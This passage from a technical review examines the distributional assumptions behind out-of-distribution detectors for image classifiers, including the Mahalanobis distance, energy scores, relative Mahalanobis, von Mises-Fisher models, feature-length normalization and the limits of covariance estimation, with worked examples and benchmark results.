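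$$P(y=c\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_c^\top h+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top h+b_k}},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln r_c.$$

A softmax classifier, the standard final stage of a neural network, turns one linear score per class (a logit) into probabilities. Lee and colleagues infer that its features "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution.

The derivation can't be reversed, because different feature densities can give the same class probabilities. Suppose we multiply the joint density of features and labels, $r_c\,p(h\mid c)$, by the same non-negative function $g(h)$ for every class, and rescale so that the total probability is still one. Wherever $g$ is positive, it cancels from Bayes' rule and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. But the density of familiar inputs is now proportional to $p(h)\,g(h)$, which can have almost any shape.

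For example, let two equally common classes follow $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$. The probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-6x})$. If $g$ instead spreads familiar inputs evenly over the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5, and over their mirror images below zero, the same formula still gives the exact class probabilities, and a classifier based on it errs about once in 5,000 inputs. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to the new data puts the class means at about $-3$ and $3$, with a variance of about 2.3. An input at 3 scores almost zero, the most familiar score possible, although no familiar input falls within one unit of it.

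*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) makes the same point in terms of logits. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits does not change its class probabilities, but it does change the density computed from the logits.

A good classifier is therefore no evidence for Gaussian features. Neither is the experiment that Lee and colleagues offer in support, in which they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. Classification only compares the distances to different classes, so any factor common to all of them cancels again. In the example with the gaps, the nearest-mean rule is also right 99.98% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the claim that Lee and colleagues' result supports the assumptions.

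Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) found, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, that a model can classify images accurately but detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly. They fitted Gaussians to features from an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 network. With a tied covariance, the model classified 89.9% of images correctly, but its AUROC against house numbers was 51.1%, barely above chance. With a separate covariance for each class, accuracy fell slightly to 88.9%, while the AUROC rose to 78.1%.

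Ahuja and colleagues also trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two logits. The zeros and ones formed clouds with clearly different covariances, although the network ended in a softmax. None of this proves that features are never Gaussian. Whether they are has to be tested directly, as Müller and Hein (2025) do in *Mahalanobis++*.

### The density behind the energy score

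Some detectors skip the Gaussian and use the logits directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input with logits $f_c(x)$ as

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

and flag inputs whose energy is high. They describe this score as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs.

The common factor shows what that alignment requires. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the joint density of features and labels equals $e^{f_c}g(h)$ for some function $g$ that the classifier leaves undetermined. Summing over classes gives

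$$\ln p(h)=-E(x)+\ln g(h),$$

so energy and density are only sure to rank inputs the same way if $g$ is constant wherever inputs can fall. It can't be constant over unlimited space, because $e^{w_c^\top h+b_c}$ grows without bound and the density would not integrate to one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, give a different condition. They write each class density as $e^{f_c}$ divided by a normalizing constant, and require that constant to be the same for all classes. Writing the density in that form already assumes that $g$ is constant.

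Morteza and Li point out that the alignment fails even for tied Gaussians, where $g(h)$ is proportional to $e^{-h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h/2}$. With classes at $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the logits are $-3x-4.5$ and $3x-4.5$. The energy is $-4.5$ at $x=3$, the mean of one class, and $-25.5$ at $x=10$. The energy score therefore ranks $x=10$ as far more familiar than $x=3$, although the density is more than 40 billion times lower at $x=10$.

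Real networks often behave better than this example. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 across six novel datasets of 33.0% for energy and 51.0% for the top predicted probability. In one pair of images, the network was almost equally confident about a familiar image and a house number (1.00 and 0.99), but their energies were $-11.2$ and $-7.1$. The overall size of the logits evidently helps distinguish familiar inputs from novel ones. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but the standard training loss doesn't change when all of an input's logits shift by the same amount, so it cannot set the energy's level directly.

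Energy did less well on CIFAR-100, where Morteza and Li list an FPR95 of 73.6% for energy and 57.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. The largest improvement, to an FPR95 of 3.3%, came when Liu and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on its energies, using a large collection of web images as out-of-distribution examples. These images provided a background for comparison that the classifier's labels alone had not.

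### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Another way to bring in a background is to fit a second Gaussian. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, compute the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the training features, ignoring their labels. If $d_0(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance under this background Gaussian, the relative distance is

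$$T_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c d_c(x)-d_0(x).$$

The difference of distances is a log ratio of two fitted densities. Linderman and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write out the constant, which with larger values meaning more novel gives

$$d_c(x)-d_0(x)=2\ln\frac{\mathcal N(h(x);\mu_0,\Sigma_0)}{\mathcal N(h(x);\mu_c,\Sigma)}+\ln\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

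The last term does not depend on $x$ or $c$, so it has no effect on the ranking.

The plain distance sums one squared, rescaled deviation for each principal axis of $\Sigma$, so ordinary variation along many axes can hide a large shift along one. With 512 Gaussian features, this sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32 for familiar inputs measured from their own class mean. Shifting an input by four standard deviations along one axis raises its expected sum by only about 16, half the sum's standard deviation. The ratio can help if the classes differ only along a few axes, because $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ are then nearly equal along the rest, and subtracting $d_0$ removes most of the ordinary variation.

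Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. They found that novel images lay farther out than familiar ones along the 120 axes with the largest variance, but looked ordinary along the others. The relative distance improved detection in most of their tests, but not all.

| Familiar data | Network | AUROC, plain distance | AUROC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
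| CIFAR-100 images | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | Pre-trained vision transformer | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 images | The same, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Genomic sequences | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| User requests (CLINC) | Pre-trained language model | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| User requests (CLINC) | The same, fine-tuned on CLINC | 97.9% | 97.6% |

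Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features the classes share, leaving little for the subtraction to correct. The genomics network is also another case in which detection got worse while accuracy improved. Between an early and a late stage of training, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%.

The background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis distance, like any background distribution, is an assumption about novel inputs. Linderman and colleagues identify this assumption by comparing the score with a Bayesian model that always leaves some probability for an unseen class, whose mean is drawn from the same broad Gaussian as the means of the known classes. When each known class is compact relative to the whole dataset and has many examples, the relative distance closely tracks the log odds that an input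 belongs to such a new class. The assumption suits near-OOD inputs, such as a new kind of animal among photographs of animals. It is less suitable for inputs that are extreme only along an axis where the known classes don't differ, because the distances to the known classes and to the background then grow by nearly the same amount, and the deviation cancels however large it is.

### Other shapes

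The tied covariance is the easiest assumption to relax. If each class has its own matrix $\Sigma_c$, distance alone no longer measures density, and the detector must use the score $d_c(x)+\ln|\Sigma_c|$, as Ahuja and colleagues note. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 100. Inputs one standard deviation from their class means have equal Mahalanobis distances, but the density in the wide class is ten times lower. In one layer of a digit classifier, with pictures of clothing as the novel inputs, separate matrices raised the AUROC from 75.3% to 93.5%. But for a CIFAR-10 network and pictures of scenes, the tied covariance did slightly better, at 84.3% compared with 82.9% for separate matrices.

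A diagonal covariance matrix keeps a variance for every feature but assumes that features are uncorrelated within a class, which for Gaussians makes them independent. Each class still forms an ellipsoid, but its axes must line up with the individual features, so rotating the features can make the assumption true or false. Linderman and colleagues found that when the ImageNet features of a class vary more than average in one direction, they tend to do so in nearly all directions, so the class's variances need not all be estimated independently.

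A single Gaussian always peaks at its mean, whatever its covariance. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this restriction by modelling a class as several clouds. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of points along the edge of an ellipse, where one Gaussian assigns its highest density to the empty centre, while a mixture of ten follows the edge. In the earlier example with gaps, two components per class would likewise give the empty space around 3 a low density. A mixture requires choosing the number of components, and each component with a full covariance adds another matrix to estimate. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) reduces the features of a robot-control model to 64 dimensions before applying a mixture to them.

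Other designers rescale every feature vector to length one, so that only its direction matters. The usual density on the resulting sphere is the von Mises-Fisher distribution,

$$p(z\mid c)=Z(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\mu_c^\top z},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean direction of the class, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class gathers around it, and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to one. At $\kappa=0$ the distribution is uniform over the sphere. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) calls it the analogue of a spherical Gaussian, and the algebra is short: for unit vectors, $\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2=2-2\mu_c^\top z$, so the density falls off with squared distance exactly as a Gaussian's does. It assumes that a class spreads equally in every direction around its mean, and that the length of the original vector can be ignored.

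Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use this distribution to give an energy-type score the density it otherwise lacks. If all classes are equally common and share one $\kappa$, then

$$\ln p(z)=\ln\sum_c e^{\kappa\mu_c^\top z}+\text{constant},$$

and the sum on the right is the one that a softmax classifier on the sphere already computes. It also avoids estimating a large covariance matrix. But Burapacheep and Li train the network only to maximize the probability of the correct class, and a common factor on the sphere would cancel from that probability too. The score equals the log-density if the features follow the assumed distribution, and the training objective alone does not ensure that they do.

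The basic version also gives each class a single peak, a limitation that *MARVEL* (2026) acknowledges. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses several mean directions per class for this reason, and *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) lets the number of directions change during training.

Peng and colleagues aim at a wider range of shapes, the exponential families, which include Gaussian, gamma and many other distributions. Every regular member has a density of the form

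$$p(h\mid c)=e^{-D_\varphi(h,\mu_c)-g_\varphi(h)},$$

where $D_\varphi$ is a Bregman divergence. This is a kind of distance built from a convex function $\varphi$: it measures how far $\varphi(h)$ lies above the tangent to $\varphi$ at $\mu_c$. ConjNorm restricts $\varphi$ to $\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert_q^2$, with $q=p/(p-1)$, so that choosing a shape means choosing one number, $p$. At $p=2$ the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance and the classes are spherical Gaussians.

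Peng and colleagues then treat $g_\varphi(h)$ as a constant. It doesn't depend on the class, but it can depend on the input, so this discards a factor shared by all classes that matters for novelty. The term is constant for spherical Gaussians, but not for an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, whose density is highest at zero. Dropping it there leaves a function proportional to $x\,e^{-x/\mu}$, which is zero at zero and peaks at $\mu$, so the most common inputs, those near zero, would look the most novel.

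The detector nevertheless did well in Peng and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 92.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.5% for GEM and 82.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. The gap between GEM and the Mahalanobis distance is much wider here than in Morteza and Li's comparison, so the networks or implementations probably matter. Detection was best with $p$ between 2 and 3 rather than at 2, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is too narrow. But they judged $p$ by FPR95, which depends on the novel images as well as on how well the density fits the familiar ones.

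Even detectors that only clip or rescale individual features can correspond to distributional assumptions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best adjustment when the novel features follow a Gaussian, Laplace or inverse Gaussian distribution, and compares the results with existing methods.

### What each assumption costs

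These shapes require very different numbers of parameters. A symmetric covariance matrix for $D$ features has $D(D+1)/2$ distinct entries. The table shows how many parameters describe the spread of the data for a network with 2,048 features and ten classes. The class means add about 20,480 more in each row, except that two-component mixtures add twice as many and three-component mixtures add three times as many.

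| Assumed shape | Assumption about each class | Parameters for the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Von Mises-Fisher, shared $\kappa$ | Equal spread around one direction on a sphere | 1 |
| Gaussian, diagonal covariance per class | An ellipsoid lined up with the features | 20,480 |
| Gaussian, tied covariance | The same ellipsoid for every class | 2,098,176 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, with one Gaussian for all the data as background | 4,196,352 |
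| Gaussian, separate covariances | Its own ellipsoid | 20,981,760 |
| Three Gaussians per class, full covariances | Three ellipsoids | 62,945,280 |

Stronger assumptions about the shape of the data require fewer examples but can be less accurate. The tied Gaussian is a special case of separate Gaussians, so with unlimited data the separate version fits at least as well. With limited data, the separate version may be unusable. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than features is singular, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. If 2,842 inputs, the number in the Alzheimer's collection, were divided equally among ten classes, each class would have about 284, too few to invert a separate matrix of 2,048 features. Pooling all 2,842 inputs gives enough examples to invert a tied matrix of that size, though the estimate can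 still be unstable.

A false assumption can therefore be the better choice. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that they differ by more than sampling error explains, so the tied model is wrong for those features. Yet their model with a full matrix for every class could still overfit, even though it pulled the matrices towards a common average. They turned to diagonal matrices as a simpler alternative.

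## Whether real features have the assumed shape

A designer with few examples may knowingly choose the wrong covariance model. There is less need to do so with ImageNet's more than one million training images, and the main question is then whether the features have the assumed shape. The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Either assumption can hold without the other. Classes can be Gaussian with different spreads, or they can share one covariance matrix and still produce far more extreme values than a Gaussian would.

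### How to check the shape

A quantile plot compares the features along one direction with a normal distribution. The class means are subtracted, and the results are divided by the standard deviation, sorted, and plotted against the values a normal distribution would produce at the same ranks. Gaussian data fall on a straight diagonal line. Heavy-tailed data can stay close to that line in the middle and bend away at the ends. In a normal distribution, 97.5% of values lie below 1.96 and 99.9% lie below 3.1. In a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the corresponding values are 1.84 and 5.9. The ends matter most here because a detector's threshold usually lies there.

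Normality tests reduce this comparison to one number. The Shapiro-Wilk test, roughly speaking, measures how closely the sorted values follow the straight line, and rejects normality if the fit is too poor. It examines one feature at a time, which suits detectors that treat features separately. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such detector, which models each class as a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix.

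But a vector can fail to be Gaussian even if each of its coordinates is, because its projection onto every other direction must be Gaussian too. Let $X$ follow $N(0,1)$, and let $Y$ equal $X$ or $-X$ with equal probability, independently of $X$. Both coordinates are exactly normal and they are uncorrelated, yet every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. A Gaussian fitted to these points has circular contours. It gives the point $(2,0)$ a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4, below the usual 5% threshold of 5.99, although no familiar input can fall there. A quantile plot of $X+Y$ would reveal the problem, since $X+Y$ is zero half the time.

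The results of normality tests also depend on sample size. A test on a small sample can miss a large departure from normality, while a test on a million images will reject normality even if the departure is trivial. When data are plentiful, the size of the departure is more informative than whether the test rejects normality.

A third check uses all the features at once. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its squared length has

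$$\text{mean}=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\lVert\mu\rVert^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_i\left(2\lambda_i^2+4\lambda_i\mu_i^2\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. Müller and Hein use this to show that the feature vectors of a high-dimensional Gaussian class should all have about the same length. With 1,024 independent $N(0,1)$ features, 95% of lengths fall between 30.6 and 33.4. The band is wider if a few directions hold most of the variance, so the fair comparison is with lengths simulated from the fitted Gaussian.

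### Feature lengths in ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein started from the observation that the Mahalanobis distance can detect OOD inputs less well with a more accurate classifier. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. Another transformer, ViT-B16, reaches 84.5% with a training recipe called augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. On NINCO, the hand-picked near-OOD set, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the augreg network.

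For SwinV2-B, feature lengths simulated from the fitted Gaussians stayed in a narrow band, but the real lengths varied widely, both between and within classes. Quantile plots along three directions showed heavy tails for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3-B, a third transformer. The augreg network's lengths and quantiles were both close to what a Gaussian would give.

Feature vectors' varying lengths and heavy tails may well have the same cause. If some images have all their features multiplied by a large factor and others by a small one, the values along any direction follow a mixture of wide and narrow distributions. Such a mixture has heavy tails even when each component is normal.

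For the second claim, that all classes share a covariance, Müller and Hein compare each class's covariance $\Sigma_c$ with the tied matrix $\Sigma$. They compute

$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2},\qquad \mathbb E_u\!\left[(u^\top A_cu)^2\right]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+(\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{D(D+2)},$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length one and $D$ is the number of features, and average the result over classes. The multiplication by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the features so that the tied variance is 1 in every direction. The score is therefore the average squared relative error from using the tied variance in place of the class's own. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg network. Taking square roots, the typical error is about 51%, 49% and 22%.

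Sampling error explains almost none of this. A variance estimated from $n$ Gaussian values has a squared relative error of about $2/n$, which is 0.002 for a class of 1,000 images. The second claim is clearly false even for the augreg network, the best case. This agrees with Linderman and colleagues' finding that ImageNet classes differ in covariance by more than chance would explain.

The shape depends on details of training, and can differ between networks with similar accuracy. Another version of ViT-B16, augreg2, starts from the same pre-trained weights as the augreg network and differs only in the learning rate and augmentations used in the final round of training. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its feature lengths vary widely, its deviation score is 0.14, and its FPR95 on NINCO is 69.8%.

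Varying lengths harm detection because the Mahalanobis distance partly measures length. With SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors got high novelty scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether or not they were familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the features of the novel images and leaving those of the familiar images unchanged. Doubling the novel images' features brought the FPR95 to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every novel image as familiar, and so did multiplying them by zero, which gave them all the same feature vector.

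Averaged over the training set, the squared distance of an input from its own class mean equals the number of features, here 1,024, whatever the shape of the data. The zero vector is accepted as familiar if it lies within the threshold of any class mean, as it does when the spread within classes is large compared with the distance of the class means from zero.

This probably explains some failures on even very simple images. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations in a network, and so short feature vectors. The Mahalanobis distance with SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 10% or more on ten of 17 sets of such simple synthetic images. But the natural novel images in NINCO tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, so a detector can't simply treat short vectors as novel.

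### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. The scaled vectors lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian also lie close to a sphere. By the earlier checks, the scaled features came closer to the assumed shape. The tails in the quantile plots shrank, and the deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B, while it stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network.

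They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five novel datasets, including NINCO.

| Network | FPR95, five datasets: plain | Scaled | FPR95, NINCO: plain | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
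| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

Scaling lowered the five-dataset average for 41 of the 44 networks. The overall mean fell by 7.6 points. The contrastive ResNet-50, whose training pulls images of the same class together, is an extreme case, but it accounts for only 1.2 of those points, so the improvement doesn't depend on it. The three networks whose results Müller and Hein highlight had failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 sets of synthetic images, and failed on none after scaling.

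The last three rows are the exceptions. Two are augreg networks, whose lengths were already well behaved, so scaling had little to correct and may have removed some useful information. The ordinary ResNet-50 is harder to explain, because its FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD datasets but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD datasets.

Newer results for that network differ. *MahaVar* uses the same five datasets but different trained weights. In its tests, scaling cut the FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 83.9% to 45.1% but barely changed it for a ViT-B (48.4% and 48.9%).

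Part of the ResNet-50 improvement may have nothing to do with shape. The *MahaVar* experiments add 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix to keep it invertible. The variances of unit-length features sum to at most 1, while the terms added across 2,048 features sum to 2.05. At least two-thirds of the total variance in the final matrix therefore comes from the added terms and is equal in all directions. This is strong shrinkage, meaning that it pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix, and it could change detection a good deal by itself.

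### When a wrong shape matters

A detector uses its density only to rank inputs, so a false assumption can lower the AUROC only if it changes the ranking. Heavy tails alone don't necessarily change it. For example, if the features of a single class follow a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the density always decreases as Mahalanobis distance increases, as it does for a Gaussian, so ranking inputs by distance is equivalent to ranking them by density.

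In that case, a threshold calculated from the Gaussian formula produces too many false alarms. With two features, a threshold of 9.21 on the squared distance should give a 1% false alarm rate, but 3.1% of the t-distributed inputs exceed it. Taking the threshold from held-out scores fixes this without changing the density model.

Differences between classes do more damage because they change how the detector ranks inputs. Suppose two equally common, well-separated classes lie on a line, with variances of 1 and 9. The tied variance is 5, and a 5% false alarm rate requires flagging everything more than 4.93 from the nearest mean. Practically all the false alarms then come from the wide class, and the detector flags 10% of that class's inputs. It accepts an input 4 units from the narrow class's mean and flags one 5 units from the wide class's mean, although the density at the flagged input is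 about 250 times higher.

SwinV2-B showed signs of this. At a 5% false alarm rate, the familiar images that the plain detector flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 images per class, so flagging 5% of them at random would reach about 920 classes, rather than the 1,000 that Müller and Hein take as the ideal. Scaling raised the number to 728, still well short of 920.

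Across networks, though, the size of the violation is only weakly related to how well the detector works. Müller and Hein list deviation scores for eleven networks, and the correlation between those scores and the plain FPR95 on NINCO is only about 0.16. ConvNeXtV2-B has a score of 0.23, nearly as bad as SwinV2-B's, yet its FPR95 of 30.3% is slightly better than the augreg network's. The drop in deviation score after scaling correlates better with the improvement in FPR95, at about 0.64, but this correlation disappears without SwinV2-B and the augreg network. The experiment that stretched and shrank the novel features shows directly that length distorts the score, but it is less certain that scaling works because it makes the features more Gaussian.

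A better fit can come with worse detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted the usual tied Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. The model's fit to familiar images got progressively worse, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, rose at every step. The large artificial variance in the *MahaVar* experiments is therefore also a plausible reason for their ResNet-50 result.

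They give a one-feature example of this. Familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$, novel ones follow $N(2,1)$, and the detector assumes a density $N(m,1)$. Setting $m=0$ gives the exact density of familiar inputs, and flagging low-density inputs as novel then has an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving $m$ towards minus infinity makes the model fit the familiar inputs very badly, but it then ranks larger values as more novel, which is the best possible test here and has an AUROC of 92.1%. The model's error improves detection because the novel inputs happen to lie above the familiar ones. If they followed $N(-2,1)$ instead, the same model would have an AUROC of 7.9%.

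*MahaVar* moves away from the full Gaussian model. It builds on neural collapse, a pattern observed late in training in which the features of each class move closer to their mean and the class means become equally far apart. A familiar input should then be close to one mean and far from all the others. If the means of $C$ classes are a distance $K$ apart, an input exactly at its class mean has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$. The variance of these squared distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. A novel input at similar distances from all the means has a variance close to zero.

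The MahaVar detector therefore subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance. The subtraction lowered the average FPR95 across three ImageNet networks from 47.4% to 44.7% on scaled features. The variance alone was a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9%. The benefit was smallest for the ViT-B, whose AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. Equally spaced means for 1,000 classes need at least 999 dimensions, but that network has 768 features.

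If familiar features followed tied Gaussians and novel ones were uniform, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that adding a term to the smallest distance would barely improve detection. Given the observed improvement, at least one of the two assumptions must be false for these networks, but the result doesn't show which one. The weight on the variance was also tuned on novel images.

Tighter class clusters do not always improve detection either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* examines CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres. For a CIFAR-10 network, mean AUROC was 93.7% with the penalty and 94.8% without it, although accuracy was slightly higher with it. One proposed explanation is that squeezing the classes makes the tied covariance harder to invert reliably. The evidence is thin because the comparison uses one training run of each version, and five runs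 with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, not much less than the difference between the two versions.

### What the features leave out

The discussion so far has taken the features as given and considered only their density. Li and colleagues argue that this addresses the wrong question. A designer can use the density to judge whether a feature vector is unusual, but wants to know whether the input came from another distribution. If the network has discarded whatever makes the input novel, the feature vector will not look unusual even though the input came from another distribution.

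Suppose an image has two independent attributes, both following $N(0,1)$ for familiar inputs, and that novel inputs differ only in the first, which follows $N(3,1)$. A detector that uses the first attribute catches 91% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. But if the classifier needs only the second attribute and training removes the first, familiar and novel features have identical distributions. The likelihood ratio is then 1 everywhere, so any test on the features with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of novel inputs. Neither a better assumed shape nor more data would help, because even the exact density could not distinguish the two groups.

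Classifiers are likely to discard information in this way. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

The same objection applies to detectors that use the classifier's output, because that output is computed from the features. Li and colleagues add that such detectors treat uncertainty about an input's label as uncertainty about whether the input is out-of-distribution. A network can have low confidence in its label for an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, while the networks they tested were as confident about striped textures as about familiar images.

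To measure how much information larger networks discard, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of known novel images. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that another rule would find. In the earlier example with familiar inputs at $N(0,1)$ and novel ones at $N(0,0.01)$, no linear rule beats an AUROC of 50%, while the likelihood ratio reaches 94%. The Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear in the features, so the linear classifier's error need not limit it.

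They also measured how much detection suffers from features that are present but irrelevant. Keeping only the principal components that best distinguished a given novel dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the novel images to choose the components, so the unknown $p_{\text{out}}$ is a problem in feature space too. For one transformer, the components that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

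Showing the network some novel examples during training helps only if they resemble the novel inputs that come later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

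The objection sets a limit on detection but doesn't show that current detectors have reached it. Müller and Hein cut SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% without changing the network. The network's features therefore held enough information to detect at least 68.7% of the NINCO images at a 5% false alarm rate. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed to use much of that information, so the score caused a large part of the error for this network and dataset.

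Designers can also choose features that discard less information. Earlier layers keep more of the texture and colour that a classifier later drops, which may be why combining several layers helped Lee and colleagues' detector. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding an earlier layer raised mean AUROC from 92.7% to 93.7%, but this difference is again close to the variation between training runs.

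Broad pre-training has better support, and Li and colleagues themselves call it useful. A network trained to distinguish many kinds of things is less likely to discard the features that separate dogs from cats. When they used the top predicted probability to detect ImageNet-OOD images, the FPR95 was 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% for a very large transformer pre-trained on images from the web, which still missed more than half of the novel images. Some of the benefit of pre-training may also come from earlier exposure to the supposedly novel classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which many networks are first trained, and Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for those networks while their accuracy hardly changed.

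A detector also has to discard some information, because every new photograph differs from all earlier ones in some detail. Li and colleagues agree that it needs a coarse description that leaves most details out. They imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A density over breeds would make a typical dog look 100 times more novel than a typical cat, which is useless for finding pictures that show neither animal. Only the designer can specify that the features should drop the breed and keep the species.

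A designer with some examples of likely novelties can check whether the problem lies in the score or the features. If a flexible classifier trained on the features separates held-out familiar and novel examples well but the Mahalanobis distance doesn't, a better score could help. If the classifier fails despite plenty of examples, the features are more likely the problem. Either result applies only to the kind of novelty in the examples.

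## Fitting a Gaussian to too few examples

Even if the features carry the information a detector needs and follow a Gaussian distribution, the detector can fail because its mean and covariance are estimated from a finite sample. The covariance estimate is the less reliable of the two. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance, so the directions with the smallest estimated variance get the largest weights, and a small error in those variances changes the score a great deal.

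### When the matrix has no inverse

The sample covariance of $n$ feature vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with mean $\bar h$ is

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top.$$

The $n$ deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. For example, three points in three-dimensional space always lie in a plane and don't vary perpendicular to it. The rank of the estimated covariance $S$, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero variance, is therefore at most $n-1$. If $n$ is no larger than the number of features $d$, at least one direction has an estimated variance of zero, and $S$ has no inverse. The fitted Gaussian then puts all its probability on a flat slice of the feature space, and nearly every new input gets an infinite novelty score, whether or not it resembles the training data.

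Software can avoid the division by zero with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and gives every other direction a weight of zero. An input can then differ from the familiar data by any amount along one of those directions without changing its score.

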